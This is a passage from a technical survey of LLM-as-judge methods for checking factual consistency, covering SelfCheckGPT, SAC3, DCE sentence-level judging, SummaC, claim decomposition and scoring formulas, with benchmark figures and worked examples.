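The result was the opposite on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference. Splitting the candidate beat whole-text judging by 0.5 to 3.25 points. The differences for Opus-4.6 and GPT-4.1 come from four questions each and could be chance. Those for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet-4.6 are statistically significant, with splitting doing better on 12 questions and worse on none. In one example, the question is which side of the road you have to drive on, the reference is that it depends on the country, and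 the candidate is "You have to drive on the right side of the road". Opus-4.6 correctly called this unsupported when it split the candidate, but partially supported when it judged the whole text.

Zhang counted the tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, in both the prompt and the output. Opus-4.6 used an average of 493 tokens per ASQA row with whole-text judging, 570 when it split the candidate, 631 when it split the reference and 852 when it split both. Across judges, splitting the reference used 28–29% more tokens than whole-text judging on ASQA, which seems a small increase for such a large gain. On QAMPARI it used 63–69% more for practically no gain, because whole-text judging was already above 99%. Splitting both always used the most tokens, and on ASQA it was clearly less accurate than splitting the reference alone. On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate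 used 8 to 28 fewer tokens than whole-text judging.

### Whether an omission is an error

The bridge texts at the start of this section are adapted from one of Zhang's ASQA rows. The question was when construction of the bridge started, and the candidate gave only the 1923 date. Opus-4.6 rated the candidate "supported" when it split the candidate, and "partially supported" when it judged the whole text or split the reference. "Partially supported" is correct by Zhang's labels, but most people who ask when construction started would be satisfied with 1923.

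To check this, Zhang labelled 60 of the rows, 20 from each dataset. These labels matched the constructed ones on 51 rows. The other nine were all ASQA half-answers that Zhang considered fully supported. For example, one candidate gave 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The reference also gave the date Congress passed it, which wasn't needed to answer the question.

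Changing nine labels reversed the order of the designs. This table shows how many of the 60 rows each design got right:

| Judge and labels | Split candidate | Whole text | Split reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.6, constructed labels | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus-4.6, author's labels | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1, constructed labels | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1, author's labels | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, constructed labels | 48 | 50 | 55 |
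| Gemini Flash Lite, author's labels | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The sample is tiny, and the one person who labelled it may have seen the judges' verdicts. Splitting the candidate matches the author's labels on only one or two more rows than judging the whole text. The reversal is still informative because it is almost mechanical. A design that is better at spotting omissions loses more when omissions stop counting as errors.

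A further test used 100 answers that Opus-4.6 and Sonnet-4.6 wrote to 50 ASQA questions. Zhang labelled the full answers "supported" without checking that they covered everything in the reference. Judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of them. Some of those answers were probably incomplete, so this isn't a clean measure of error, but it does give an idea of what happens when an ordinary answer must match every point in a detailed reference.

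The first decision is whether an omission counts as an error. If it doesn't, checking the candidate against the reference is enough. If it does, evaluators also need to check the reference against the candidate and report the two results separately, because averaging them hides which kind of error occurred.

Before the reverse check, evaluators should cut the reference down to the points that a good answer must contain, or the judge will penalize answers for leaving out background. The same approach works for summaries in which some omissions are dangerous. A summary of a patient's hospital stay can leave out most of the notes but not a drug allergy. The judge should therefore look in the summary for each fact on a short list of required facts, since looking for every sentence of the notes would be useless.

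### Two responses to the same question

When there is no source or reference answer, one can ask the model the same question again and compare the responses. The idea is that facts the model has learned will tend to recur across responses, while made-up details will tend to vary.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this into a sentence-level check. They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage on each of 238 subjects, mostly people. That passage was the candidate. They then had GPT-3 write 20 more passages from the same prompt, with a setting that made its word choices more random, and used each of these as a reference. In the most accurate version of the method, an LLM judge sees one candidate sentence and one of the 20 passages, and answers whether the passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is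 the average:

S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢₙ

Here xᵢₙ is the value for sentence i and passage n, and N is 20. A high score means the sentence is probably false, which is the reverse of the scores above.

The direction of the check also affects how omissions are scored. The judge should answer "No" whether a passage contradicts a detail or doesn't mention it. A true but obscure detail that appears in only five of the 20 passages therefore gets 15 "No" answers out of 20, a score of 0.75, and looks invented. Using many passages instead of one reduces this problem because a fact has more chances to appear.

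Human readers labelled all 1,908 sentences and found 73% of them at least partly wrong. Manakul and colleagues measured success by AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would get an AUC-PR equal to the share of sentences in the target group, not 0.5. The final column gives the Pearson correlation with the human scores for whole passages.

| Check | Finding wrong sentences (AUC-PR) | Finding accurate sentences (AUC-PR) | Whole passages (Pearson) |
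|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.730 | 0.270 | – |
| GPT-3's average word probability | 0.832 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| Entailment model, 20 passages | 0.925 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
| LLM judge, 20 passages | 0.934 | 0.671 | 0.783 |
| LLM judge, real Wikipedia paragraph | 0.936 | 0.731 | 0.859 |

The judge did better when it checked sentences against a single real paragraph, the opening of the subject's Wikipedia article, than against 20 generated passages. A passage had about eight sentences, so the real paragraph required about eight judgments per passage, compared with about 160 for the generated ones. Checking against generated passages makes sense only when no trustworthy text is available.

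Later studies have been less encouraging. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested a family of such methods on five newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with ten extra responses per question. The best AUROC was 0.716 for sentences and 0.80 for single claims. An LLM produced the ground-truth labels by comparing each statement with Wikipedia, so these figures don't measure agreement with people. On a set of web questions, *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) reports an AUC-PR of 0.54 for the LLM-judge version of SelfCheckGPT and 0.66 for its own method, which checks a few key facts in each answer.

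Both studies found that about five extra responses worked as well as a larger number. Bouchard and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring a single claim. Asking whether the other responses supported the claim always worked better than asking whether they failed to contradict it. So an omission from another response seems worth counting against a claim, even though it is weak evidence.

### Rewording the question and asking a second model

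Repeating a question can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Is 3691 a prime number?" GPT-3.5 answered no each time, usually with the explanation that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13. But 3691 is prime, and the same model answered correctly when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?"

SAC3, the method in that paper, therefore varies both the question and the model. The model writes ten rewordings of the question, discards any that change its meaning, and answers the rest. A second model can answer them too. A judge compares each new question-and-answer pair with the original pair, because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" The score is the share of new pairs that differ in meaning from the original. Unlike SelfCheckGPT's comparison, this one is meant to be symmetric. That suits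 short answers better than long ones, because one long response nearly always contains something that the other lacks.

The table gives AUROC for telling false answers from true ones. GPT-3.5 was the model under test, and the second model was Guanaco-33B, a small open model.

| Question set | Repeat the question | Reword it | Reword it and ask the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 | – |
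| US senators | 0.561 | 0.997 | – |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.880 |
| NQ-Open | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.727 |

The near-perfect results are for artificial questions. The right answer is always yes for the prime numbers and always no for the senators, and the false answers all follow a fixed pattern. On the ordinary factual questions in HotpotQA and NQ-Open, rewording helped by about seven points. The second model helped on HotpotQA but did worse than rewording alone on NQ-Open, where the model under test was the stronger of the two. Even on the artificial sets, rewording missed some false answers. When all the senator answers were false, it caught 97.0% of them with GPT-3.5 but only 61.6% with GPT-4.

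Several later papers have tried to make better use of other models. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools answers from a group of models, because a single model's wrong answer can win a vote among its own responses. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) avoids generating extra answers by running a second model once over the original answer and measuring how improbable the wording is under that model. This takes much less compute than resampling, though the paper doesn't claim that it always works better.

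### Errors that responses share

If two responses both wrongly state that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, each will score 1.0 against the other. Their agreement is direct evidence only that the model tends to give that answer. It is evidence that the answer is true to the extent that the model's errors vary between responses, and many errors recur. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (November 2026) still lists errors that recur in every sample as a weakness of these methods.

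Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement among model answers predicts correctness on hard questions with definite answers. Fifty-three participants from a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 answers in all. The share of answers that agreed had a Spearman correlation of only 0.20 to 0.59 with whether the majority answer was right.

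GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often and were right slightly more often. Wrong answers are more likely to match on multiple-choice questions than in free text, so the problem may be milder for long responses. But these figures are a good reason not to read a high consistency score as a probability of being right.

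Asking other models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines questions with three wrong options, where two models guessing at random would pick the same wrong answer on a third of the questions both got wrong. The models tested did so substantially more often, and two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, which suggests the problem won't disappear as models improve.

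*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Comparing responses is therefore more useful for finding answers to investigate than for confirming that they are right. If responses disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but responses that agree must still be checked against a source.

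## Splitting the text and judging each sentence

With the direction settled, the next job is to divide the candidate and get a verdict on each part. DCR gives this job to its Divide-Conquer Evaluator, or DCE, which is a language model with a fixed prompt (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the published tests). DCE works in this order:

1. The model receives the entire reference and the entire candidate.
2. It divides the candidate into k sentences.
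3. It compares each sentence with the entire reference.
4. It writes a reason for each sentence, explaining why the sentence is or isn't consistent with the reference.

In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Cui and colleagues use,

{γ₁, …, γₖ} = DCE(⟨s₁, …, sₖ⟩, R)

where sᵢ is the i-th candidate sentence, R is the reference and γᵢ is the reason for sentence i. The output at this stage is text, which a later step converts into a score.

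### The prompt

The prompt for summaries tells the model that it is an evaluator and will get an article and a summary. For each sentence of the summary, it asks the model to:

- understand all the aspects of the sentence, such as who did what, when and where
- see whether each aspect exists in the article
- if it does, compare what the sentence says about it with what the article says
- check that everything in the sentence follows directly from the article.

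The prompt adds that the summary may leave things out, and tells the model to work step by step. The answer has to be in JSON, a text format that programs can read. For the water article from the first section, it might look like this:

```
{"reason": [
   {"sentence": "Water has a smell.",
    "reason": "This sentence is consistent with the article. ..."},
   {"sentence": "Water freezes at 0 degrees.",
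    "reason": "This sentence is not consistent with the article. ..."}],
 "is_consistent": false}
```

The judge writes a reason for each sentence but gives only one true-or-false label, which covers the whole candidate. A program or a second model then has to extract the verdict on any single sentence from the written reason. Anyone adapting the prompt could avoid this by adding a true-or-false field to each sentence's entry.

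The prompt also requires each reason to begin with the verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can't influence a verdict that the model has already written. Asking for the explanation first would be safer, although this matters less with newer models that reason before they answer.

The judge's reason can be wrong even when its verdict is right. In one pair of questions from PAWS, the reference is "Should I begin with books or videos?" and the candidate is "Should I start with books or videos?" The judge correctly labeled the candidate's sentence consistent, but its stated reason was that the two were exactly the same. The error is harmless here, but it shows that the reasons may not be a reliable record of how the model compared the texts.

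### Five sentences about two footballers

One of the examples that Cui and colleagues print comes from SummEval. The article is about Paul Merson, a former Arsenal player and television pundit, and Andros Townsend, a Tottenham midfielder. Merson had criticized Townsend's selection for England, and Townsend then scored for England. Merson mocked him again after Townsend came on for the last seven minutes of a 0-0 draw with Burnley. The machine-written summary has five sentences, given here in shortened form:

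| Summary sentence | Verdict | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Merson came on with seven minutes left in his team's draw with Burnley | Inconsistent | The player who came on was Townsend |
| Townsend "scored the tottenham midfielder in the 89th minute" | Inconsistent | The article mentions no such goal, and the wording is unclear |
| Merson had another dig at Townsend after his appearance | Consistent | The article mentions this |
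| The midfielder had joined the England squad last week | Inconsistent | The article doesn't mention this |
| "Click here for all the latest arsenal news" | Inconsistent | The article provides no Arsenal news |

One sentence in five is consistent. The first sentence takes nearly all its words from the article's opening and gets only the player wrong, the kind of error word-overlap scores miss.

The fourth verdict is debatable. A picture caption in the article says Merson criticized "Townsend's call-up to the England squad last week". "Last week" could refer to the criticism or the call-up, but the article does mention a call-up, so a more lenient judge could reasonably pass the sentence.

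The fifth sentence is a leftover web link and doesn't state anything. The prompt has no category for such sentences, so the judge has to pass or fail them. Sentences like this are rare in news summaries but common in chatbot answers, which contain advice, introductions and speculation. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, had people label sentences from answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and only 63% contained a factual claim. A judge of chatbot answers needs a third option, such as "nothing to check".

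### One call or one call per sentence

The published prompt has one slot for the whole summary, so the judge handles all the sentences in one call. The alternative is to split the summary with a program and make a separate call for each sentence.

Judging all the sentences in a single call is cheaper than judging each one separately because the model processes the reference only once. If the reference has r words, the instructions p and the candidate c, a single call takes r + p + c words of input, while separate calls for k sentences take k(r + p) + c. With a 700-word article, 200 words of instructions and five sentences of 15 words, a single call takes 975 words and separate calls take 4,575. The difference in price is smaller if the provider discounts repeated text. A single call also includes the neighbouring sentences, so the judge can use them to identify who "the midfielder" is.

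However, in a single call the judge sees its earlier verdicts when it writes each new one, and they may influence it. Research on rubrics, which are lists of separate requirements for an answer, suggests that this matters. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judging all the requirements at once with judging them one by one. Judging them together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made verdicts less repeatable in seven of eight. It also made the smaller judge, a 3-billion-parameter model, more likely to answer "true", by an amount that depended on the requirement's position in the list. The stronger judge was less affected.

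*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) treats one-by-one judgments as the main method for a similar reason, the halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature raises the ratings of others. Both papers deal with requirements rather than sentences, so neither settles the question for DCE. Comparing how often a sentence-level judge and people pass first and last sentences can help show whether the judge has this problem.

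Judging each sentence in a separate call keeps one verdict from influencing the next, but it doesn't make the errors independent. A model that misreads a passage in the article may misread it in every call.

Separate calls can also run in parallel. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) speeds up VeriScore, a claim-checking method that was largely sequential, by sending the requests for all sentences together, then those for all claims. Cui and colleagues also present parallelism as an advantage of their method. They timed it on QAGS-CNN with 1 to 64 threads, and most of the speedup came from the first four. But their prompt covers a whole summary in one request, so the threads were probably processing different summaries, and a whole-text judge could be parallelized just as easily in that way.

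A compromise is to make one call per sentence but include the whole candidate and instruct the model to judge only the marked sentence. This keeps the context and separates the verdicts, but it uses k(r + p + c) words, plus a second copy of each marked sentence.

### Checking against the whole reference or one sentence at a time

DCE splits only the candidate and compares each of its sentences with the whole reference, so the candidate's sentences can come in a different order from the reference's. The conference paper by Cui and colleagues gives the example of a reference that says the sky is blue and the sea is green, and a candidate that says the sea is red and the sky is blue. A method that compared single sentences would first have to match each one to the right sentence in the other text, or else try every pair.

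Comparing pairs also fails when the evidence is spread over more than one sentence. Another of the printed examples is an article about a new history day in London, held on the anniversary of the day Big Ben started running. The article gives the date of the first history day, 31 May 2017, in one sentence and the date Big Ben started, 31 May 1859, in a much later one. A summary that called this the 158th anniversary would be right, but no single sentence of the article supports it.

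Even so, comparing pairs of sentences used to be a leading approach, because the entailment models of the time had learned from pairs of sentences and did worse on long texts. The best-known example is SummaC, which Laban and colleagues published in 2022. It splits the document into M sentences and the summary into N, and an entailment model estimates for every pair the probability that the document sentence entails the summary sentence. The result is a matrix with M rows and N columns. Here is one with invented figures for the Big Ben article:

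| Document sentence | "Big Ben started in 1859" | "The date is its 158th anniversary" |
|---|---|---|
| The history day is on the anniversary of Big Ben's first day | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| The first one is on 31 May 2017 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Big Ben's first day was 31 May 1859 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Highest in the column | 0.96 | 0.30 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest figure in each column and averages them, which gives 0.63 here. The correct sentence about the 158th anniversary gets a low score because its evidence is split between two rows. The other version sorts each column's figures into a histogram and passes the histogram through a small trained network.

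*Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether splitting both texts was the best choice. It used one entailment model on six datasets of news summaries with human labels, and set each method's cut-off on separate validation data. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over the six datasets. "Content units" are short pieces of a sentence that each state about one fact, extracted with software that identifies who did what to whom.

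| Unit of the document | Unit of the summary | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Sentence | 76.4 |
| Most relevant sentences, joined together | Sentence | 76.1 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 75.1 |
| Most relevant sentences, joined together | Content unit | 73.3 |
| Whole document | Whole summary | 72.3 |
| Sentence | Content unit | 71.4 |

The best combination left the reference whole and split the candidate into sentences, as DCE later did. But it beat sentence pairs by only 1.3 points, and the difference varied by dataset. Using the whole document raised balanced accuracy from 79.7% to 84.0% on SummEval but lowered it from 89.9% to 84.6% on FactCC, another of the six datasets. A small change to the formula had a larger effect than any of these splits. When Glover and colleagues subtracted the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, as SummaC's published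 code does by default, balanced accuracy for sentence pairs fell from 75.1% to 69.0%.

On one of the datasets, FRANK, they also measured how well each setting's scores correlated with the original graded human ratings. Joining the most relevant sentences gave the highest Pearson correlation, at 0.37, and using sentence pairs gave the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.36. Checking each sentence against the whole document gave a Pearson correlation of 0.34 and a Spearman correlation of 0.29.

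In these results, a "whole document" had at most 500 tokens, and some other entailment models did considerably worse with the longer text. Current language models can process far more than that at once, so the results are now mostly of historical interest and the original reason for splitting the reference has largely gone.

### Sentences or single claims

A single verdict on a sentence can hide a second error in it. Cui and colleagues print a summary in which a garbled sentence makes the sprinter Usain Bolt general secretary of the "iaaf/btc", the organizer and sponsor of a relay event. According to the article, Garth Gayle is general secretary of the Jamaican athletics association. The judge failed the sentence because Gayle, not Bolt, was the general secretary, but its explanation left out the wrong organization. A model then rewrote the sentence and kept the wrong organization. The judge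 failed the new version because it attributed Bolt's words to Gayle, and the explanation again left out the organization. Both verdicts were right, but anyone relying on the explanations to correct the summary would have left the wrong organization in it.

Claim-level judging is meant to prevent this. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) used the language model InstructGPT to break generated text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. The score is the share of these facts that a knowledge source supports.

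Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *FIZZ*, adapted the idea to summaries. Their method works as follows:

1. Software replaces pronouns in both the article and the summary with the names they refer to.
2. A language model, Orca-2, breaks each summary sentence into short facts that mention no more than two or three people or things.
3. An entailment model compares these facts with the summary and discards any that the summary doesn't entail.
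4. The entailment model then checks each remaining fact against the sentences of the article.

The third step exists because language models add facts that are not in the original sentence. For example, one model extracted "The mass is a noun" from a sentence about a mass that had risen 50 feet above sea level.

*SEval-Ex* (Herserant and Guigue, 2025) used the language model Qwen2.5-72B both to extract statements and to check them, and tested three versions of this method on SummEval. The basic version extracted statements from the whole article and the whole summary, then matched the two lists. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.231 with the experts' consistency ratings. Extracting from three sentences at a time raised this to 0.306. (These two figures are from the paper's results table; its text gives 0.30 and 0.39.) The third version extracted statements only from the summary and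 compared them with the original text of the article, which raised the correlation to 0.580. Breaking the article into statements seems to lose much of what the judge needs, which supports DCE's choice to leave the reference whole.

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can remove qualifiers that affect whether a claim is true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a method extracts only "France has a population of 64.5 million", a reference that includes the overseas departments will appear to contradict it. If the method keeps the whole sentence as one claim, a wrong year makes all of it count as false. *TriQua* instead extracts a main statement with separate qualifiers for the date and the exclusion, and scores each of the three parts separately, so a wrong year makes only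 one part count as false.

Splitting a sentence into claims also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into a claim about each state, and then split further until one claim is "California exists". In their comparison of four extraction methods on the same answers, VeriScore produced 7,420 claims and DnD produced 27,717. The original sentence and its context supported 99.2% of VeriScore's claims but only 89.1% of DnD's.

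A score based on claims therefore depends on who or what extracted them. Sentences are a cruder unit, but they are already in the text, different programs split the text in mostly the same places, and a sentence that fails the check is easy to find and correct.

### Sentences split in the wrong place

Sentence splitters can fail on badly punctuated text and on lists. Glover and colleagues found that NLTK, a widely used language toolkit, failed to split some summaries with bad punctuation, which were common in FRANK, so they used a different program. Metropolitansky and Larson note that NLTK treats a whole bulleted list as one sentence if the items don't end in full stops. They therefore split the text at line breaks first, then into sentences, and joined any fragment of fewer than five characters to the next sentence.

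Splitting mistakes can change the score a great deal. If one item in a five-item list is wrong, the other four should pass, but if the program treats the list as a single sentence, the whole list fails. The sign of this problem is that the number of verdicts doesn't match the number of sentences a reader would count.

When the judge splits the text itself, as in DCE, it can also skip a sentence, merge two or tidy up the wording. DCE's output repeats each sentence, so a program can join the sentences and compare the result with the original candidate. If they differ in anything other than spacing, the judge has checked a different text.

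### Pronouns and lost context

A sentence taken out of its paragraph can lose its meaning. *WildClaims* (2025), a study of factual claims in real chatbot conversations, gives the typical example "It was released in 2010", which is ambiguous unless one knows that "it" is the first iPad. A judge that sees only this sentence may fail it for being unclear, or pass it because something else in the reference came out in 2010. If the judge's stated reasons mention an unclear subject, the judge probably needs more context.

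The usual remedy for sentences that depend on context is to rewrite each one so that it stands alone. A prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tells the model to replace pronouns, partial names and abbreviations with their full forms, but only if those appear in the question or the surrounding text. If more than one reading remains reasonable, the model must answer "Cannot be decontextualized".

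Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, follows a similar rule and puts added words in brackets. If the question is about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets let a reader see which parts the model inferred.

A sentence with no pronouns can still lack context it needs. If John Smith said in a podcast about electric cars that he supports government regulations, the sentence "John Smith supports government regulations" may be untrue of his views on other subjects. Metropolitansky and Larson tested the effect of missing context by writing a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searching the web for evidence on both versions, and comparing the verdicts. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search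 engine. Some of these changes probably came from the searches finding different pages, which can't happen when the reference is fixed.

Rewriting can introduce errors. Of the three methods Liu and colleagues compared, VeriScore produced the most self-contained claims, but after looking through them, they concluded that it sometimes added information that wasn't in the original text. Rewriting can also hide an error. Suppose a summary says "Merson criticized Townsend. He then scored for England", which a reader would take to mean that Merson scored, but the article says Townsend did. A rewriting model that has seen the article may replace "he" with "Townsend", correcting the error before the judge sees it. The rewriting model should therefore see only the candidate and the user's question, if there is one.

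Showing the judge the whole candidate, as DCE does, is often simpler than rewriting sentences. Rewriting is more useful for entailment models, which need a self-contained hypothesis, and for web searches.

### Contradictions between sentences

Three statements can each be plausible, and each pair can be compatible, although all three can't be true together. For example: "The vote came before the strike", "The strike came before the resignation" and "The resignation came before the vote". He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that there are sets of any size from three claims upwards with conflicts that no check of single claims or pairs can find. (Their construction gives sets of 3, 6, 10 and so on, and adding unrelated claims fills the gaps.)

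If every sentence is checked against one reference that doesn't contradict itself, and every verdict is right, the sentences that pass can't contradict each other, because the reference supports all of them. Contradictions can get through only if the reference contradicts itself or a verdict is wrong. This is most likely when the reference is made up of several documents. For example, if one retrieved passage dates an event to 1923 and another to 1924, a candidate that gives both dates can pass on every sentence.

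A useful safeguard is to show the judge the whole candidate in one more call and ask whether all its statements can be true together. He and colleagues warn that this becomes unreliable as the number of claims grows, and that judges asked to remove the conflict tend to discard too much. Their method, QXR, divides the claims into two groups and asks the judge about each. If one group is inconsistent, QXR searches within that group. If both are consistent but the combination isn't, the conflict must involve claims from both, so QXR keeps one group fixed while it shrinks the other, then does the reverse. Once it has found a smallest set of conflicting claims, it removes as few claims as it can to resolve the conflict. In tests with several LLM judges, QXR kept substantially more valid claims than asking about everything at once.

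### Evidence scattered through a long reference

A judge given the whole reference has all the evidence but can still miss the relevant part. When this happens, the reason in its verdict is typically that the reference "does not mention" something that it does mention, as in the fourth verdict on the Merson summary.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) hid the right source among ten irrelevant documents and found that judges caught 2 to 5 percentage points fewer of the real errors. When they kept only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms by about 14%. This takes little extra work and also makes the verdicts easier for a person to check.

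Extra material that looks helpful can reduce precision. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct human-written summary alongside the article removed 82% of the gain in precision that the article had brought.

Shortening the reference is risky because the program that selects the passages may leave out the relevant one. To reduce this risk, FIZZ first checks each fact against single article sentences and, if none entails it, tries groups of up to three neighbouring sentences. Adding the groups raised average balanced accuracy only from 70.6% to 71.2%, with larger gains on some datasets and losses on others. It also wouldn't help with the 158th anniversary of Big Ben, because the two dates are too far apart in the article. If a reference fits comfortably into one prompt, it is safer to keep all of it and ask for citations.

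### Judges that use their own knowledge

A language-model judge may rely on its own knowledge of the world instead of the reference. It would then fail the summary "Water has a smell" even if the article includes that claim. It may also pass a statement that the reference doesn't contain, and this error is harder to notice because the statement is true.

Kumar and colleagues show that this knowledge is a poor substitute for the source. In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system answered that its sources didn't include the cost, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, but flagged it when given the sources too. On a large collection of labelled claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5%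 to 79.5% with it.

These experiments removed the source, so they don't measure how often a judge overrides a source it can see. That is easy to test on a small scale. One can change a well-known date or name in both the reference and the candidate, then run the check again. The verdict should stay "consistent". If it doesn't, the judge is checking facts about the world. One can also delete a well-known fact from the reference but leave it in the candidate, which should change the verdict to "inconsistent".

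The prompt's wording may contribute to the problem. DCE's prompt for comparing answers calls the reference the "true answer", which could confuse a judge if the reference is plainly false. A neutral name such as "Text A", with an instruction to ignore outside knowledge, fits the task better, but the test above is still the way to check whether the judge follows the instruction.

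## Turning sentence verdicts into one score

DCR's evaluator writes a reason for each candidate sentence, but ranking candidates or comparing the judge with human ratings requires a number. Cui and colleagues get one with a second model call, the Auto-Metric Converter (AMC), which labels each reason +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. Simple arithmetic then turns the labels into a score.

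AMC receives only the reasons, so it can't correct a wrong verdict, and it can introduce errors by misreading correct ones. For example, the judge's reason for failing one sentence about Usain Bolt also mentions that part of the sentence is in the article, which could be misread as positive. The prompt for summaries requires every reason to begin with the verdict, so a program could read the label from the opening words. The prompt for comparing answers has no such rule, so a model is more useful there.

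### The formula

With z₁ to zₖ for the k labels,

Z = (z₁ + … + zₖ + α) / (k + β)

Score = (Z + 1) / 2

The second line rescales the result from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1. α and β are corrections for reasons that don't belong in the count, and Cui and colleagues set both to 0 in their experiments. The score is then the share of sentences that are consistent. If c of the k sentences are consistent, the labels add up to c − (k − c), or 2c − k, so Z is 2c/k − 1 and the score is c/k.

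Here are the scores for four of their printed examples:

| Candidate | Labels | Z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary about Merson and Townsend | −1, −1, +1, −1, −1 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| Summary about Usain Bolt | +1, +1, −1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| "Big Ben's 150th anniversary" summary | −1 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Question comparing US and Japanese immigration law | +1, −1 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The last candidate should match a question that compares the US with Canada. It is a different question, but it gets half marks because its first sentence is the same.

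The corrections α and β are for cases in which the judge adds a comment on the whole text. In an example from Cui and colleagues, the judge gives five reasons. One is a comment that the two paragraphs are not consistent, and the other four are verdicts on single sentences, one pass and three fails. The five labels add up to −3, so the uncorrected score is (−3/5 + 1)/2 = 0.2. Setting α to 1 cancels the −1 from the overall comment, and setting β to −1 reduces the count to four. Z becomes −2/4 and the score becomes 0.25, the fraction of sentences that passed.

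These settings work only for a candidate with exactly one stray negative reason. If they were applied to a whole batch, a summary with three consistent sentences and no stray reason would get Z = 4/2 and a score of 1.5, and a one-sentence summary would cause a division by zero. It is simpler to delete the stray reason, along with any sentences that don't state anything, before counting. Without its leftover web link, the Merson summary scores 1/4 instead of 1/5.

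Cui and colleagues also tested the evaluator with and without the converter. The evaluator alone did marginally better on SummEval, but adding the converter improved results on all the other benchmarks. They measured precision, recall and F1, which require a yes-or-no answer, and elsewhere in the paper they count a candidate as consistent only if it scores 1. If they used that cut-off here, the test has little to do with averaging, because it compares the judge's overall true-or-false label with the rule that every reason must be positive. The two differ only when the label contradicts the judge's own reasons or when the converter misreads one.

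### Asking for a rating instead

The main alternative is to ask the judge to rate the whole text. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, describe the best-known version:

1. A person writes a description of the task and a criterion, such as coherence, with a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The model expands these into a list of evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and comparing the summary with them.
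3. The model receives the description, criterion, steps, article and summary, and fills in a form that asks for the score only.
4. A program multiplies each possible rating by the probability that the model assigned to it, and adds up the results.

In symbols, the score is Σ p(s) × s, where s runs over the ratings from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues added this step because, on some tasks, most texts got the same rating, often a 3. The model also nearly always gave whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, so there were many ties.

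Suppose the model rates one summary 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and another with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Both would normally get a 3, but the weighted scores are 3.2 and 2.8. On SummEval's consistency ratings, weighting raised GPT-4's Spearman correlation by only 0.006, while the generated steps raised it by 0.014.

GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings for each text and used their frequencies. Cui and colleagues object that methods based on probabilities need information that many commercial models don't provide. Sampling avoids this problem but requires generating more output. Researchers still use probabilities where they are available. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o judge that rates answers from 0 to 100. If the judge gives 30 a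 probability of 60% and 40 a probability of 40%, the score is the weighted average, 34.

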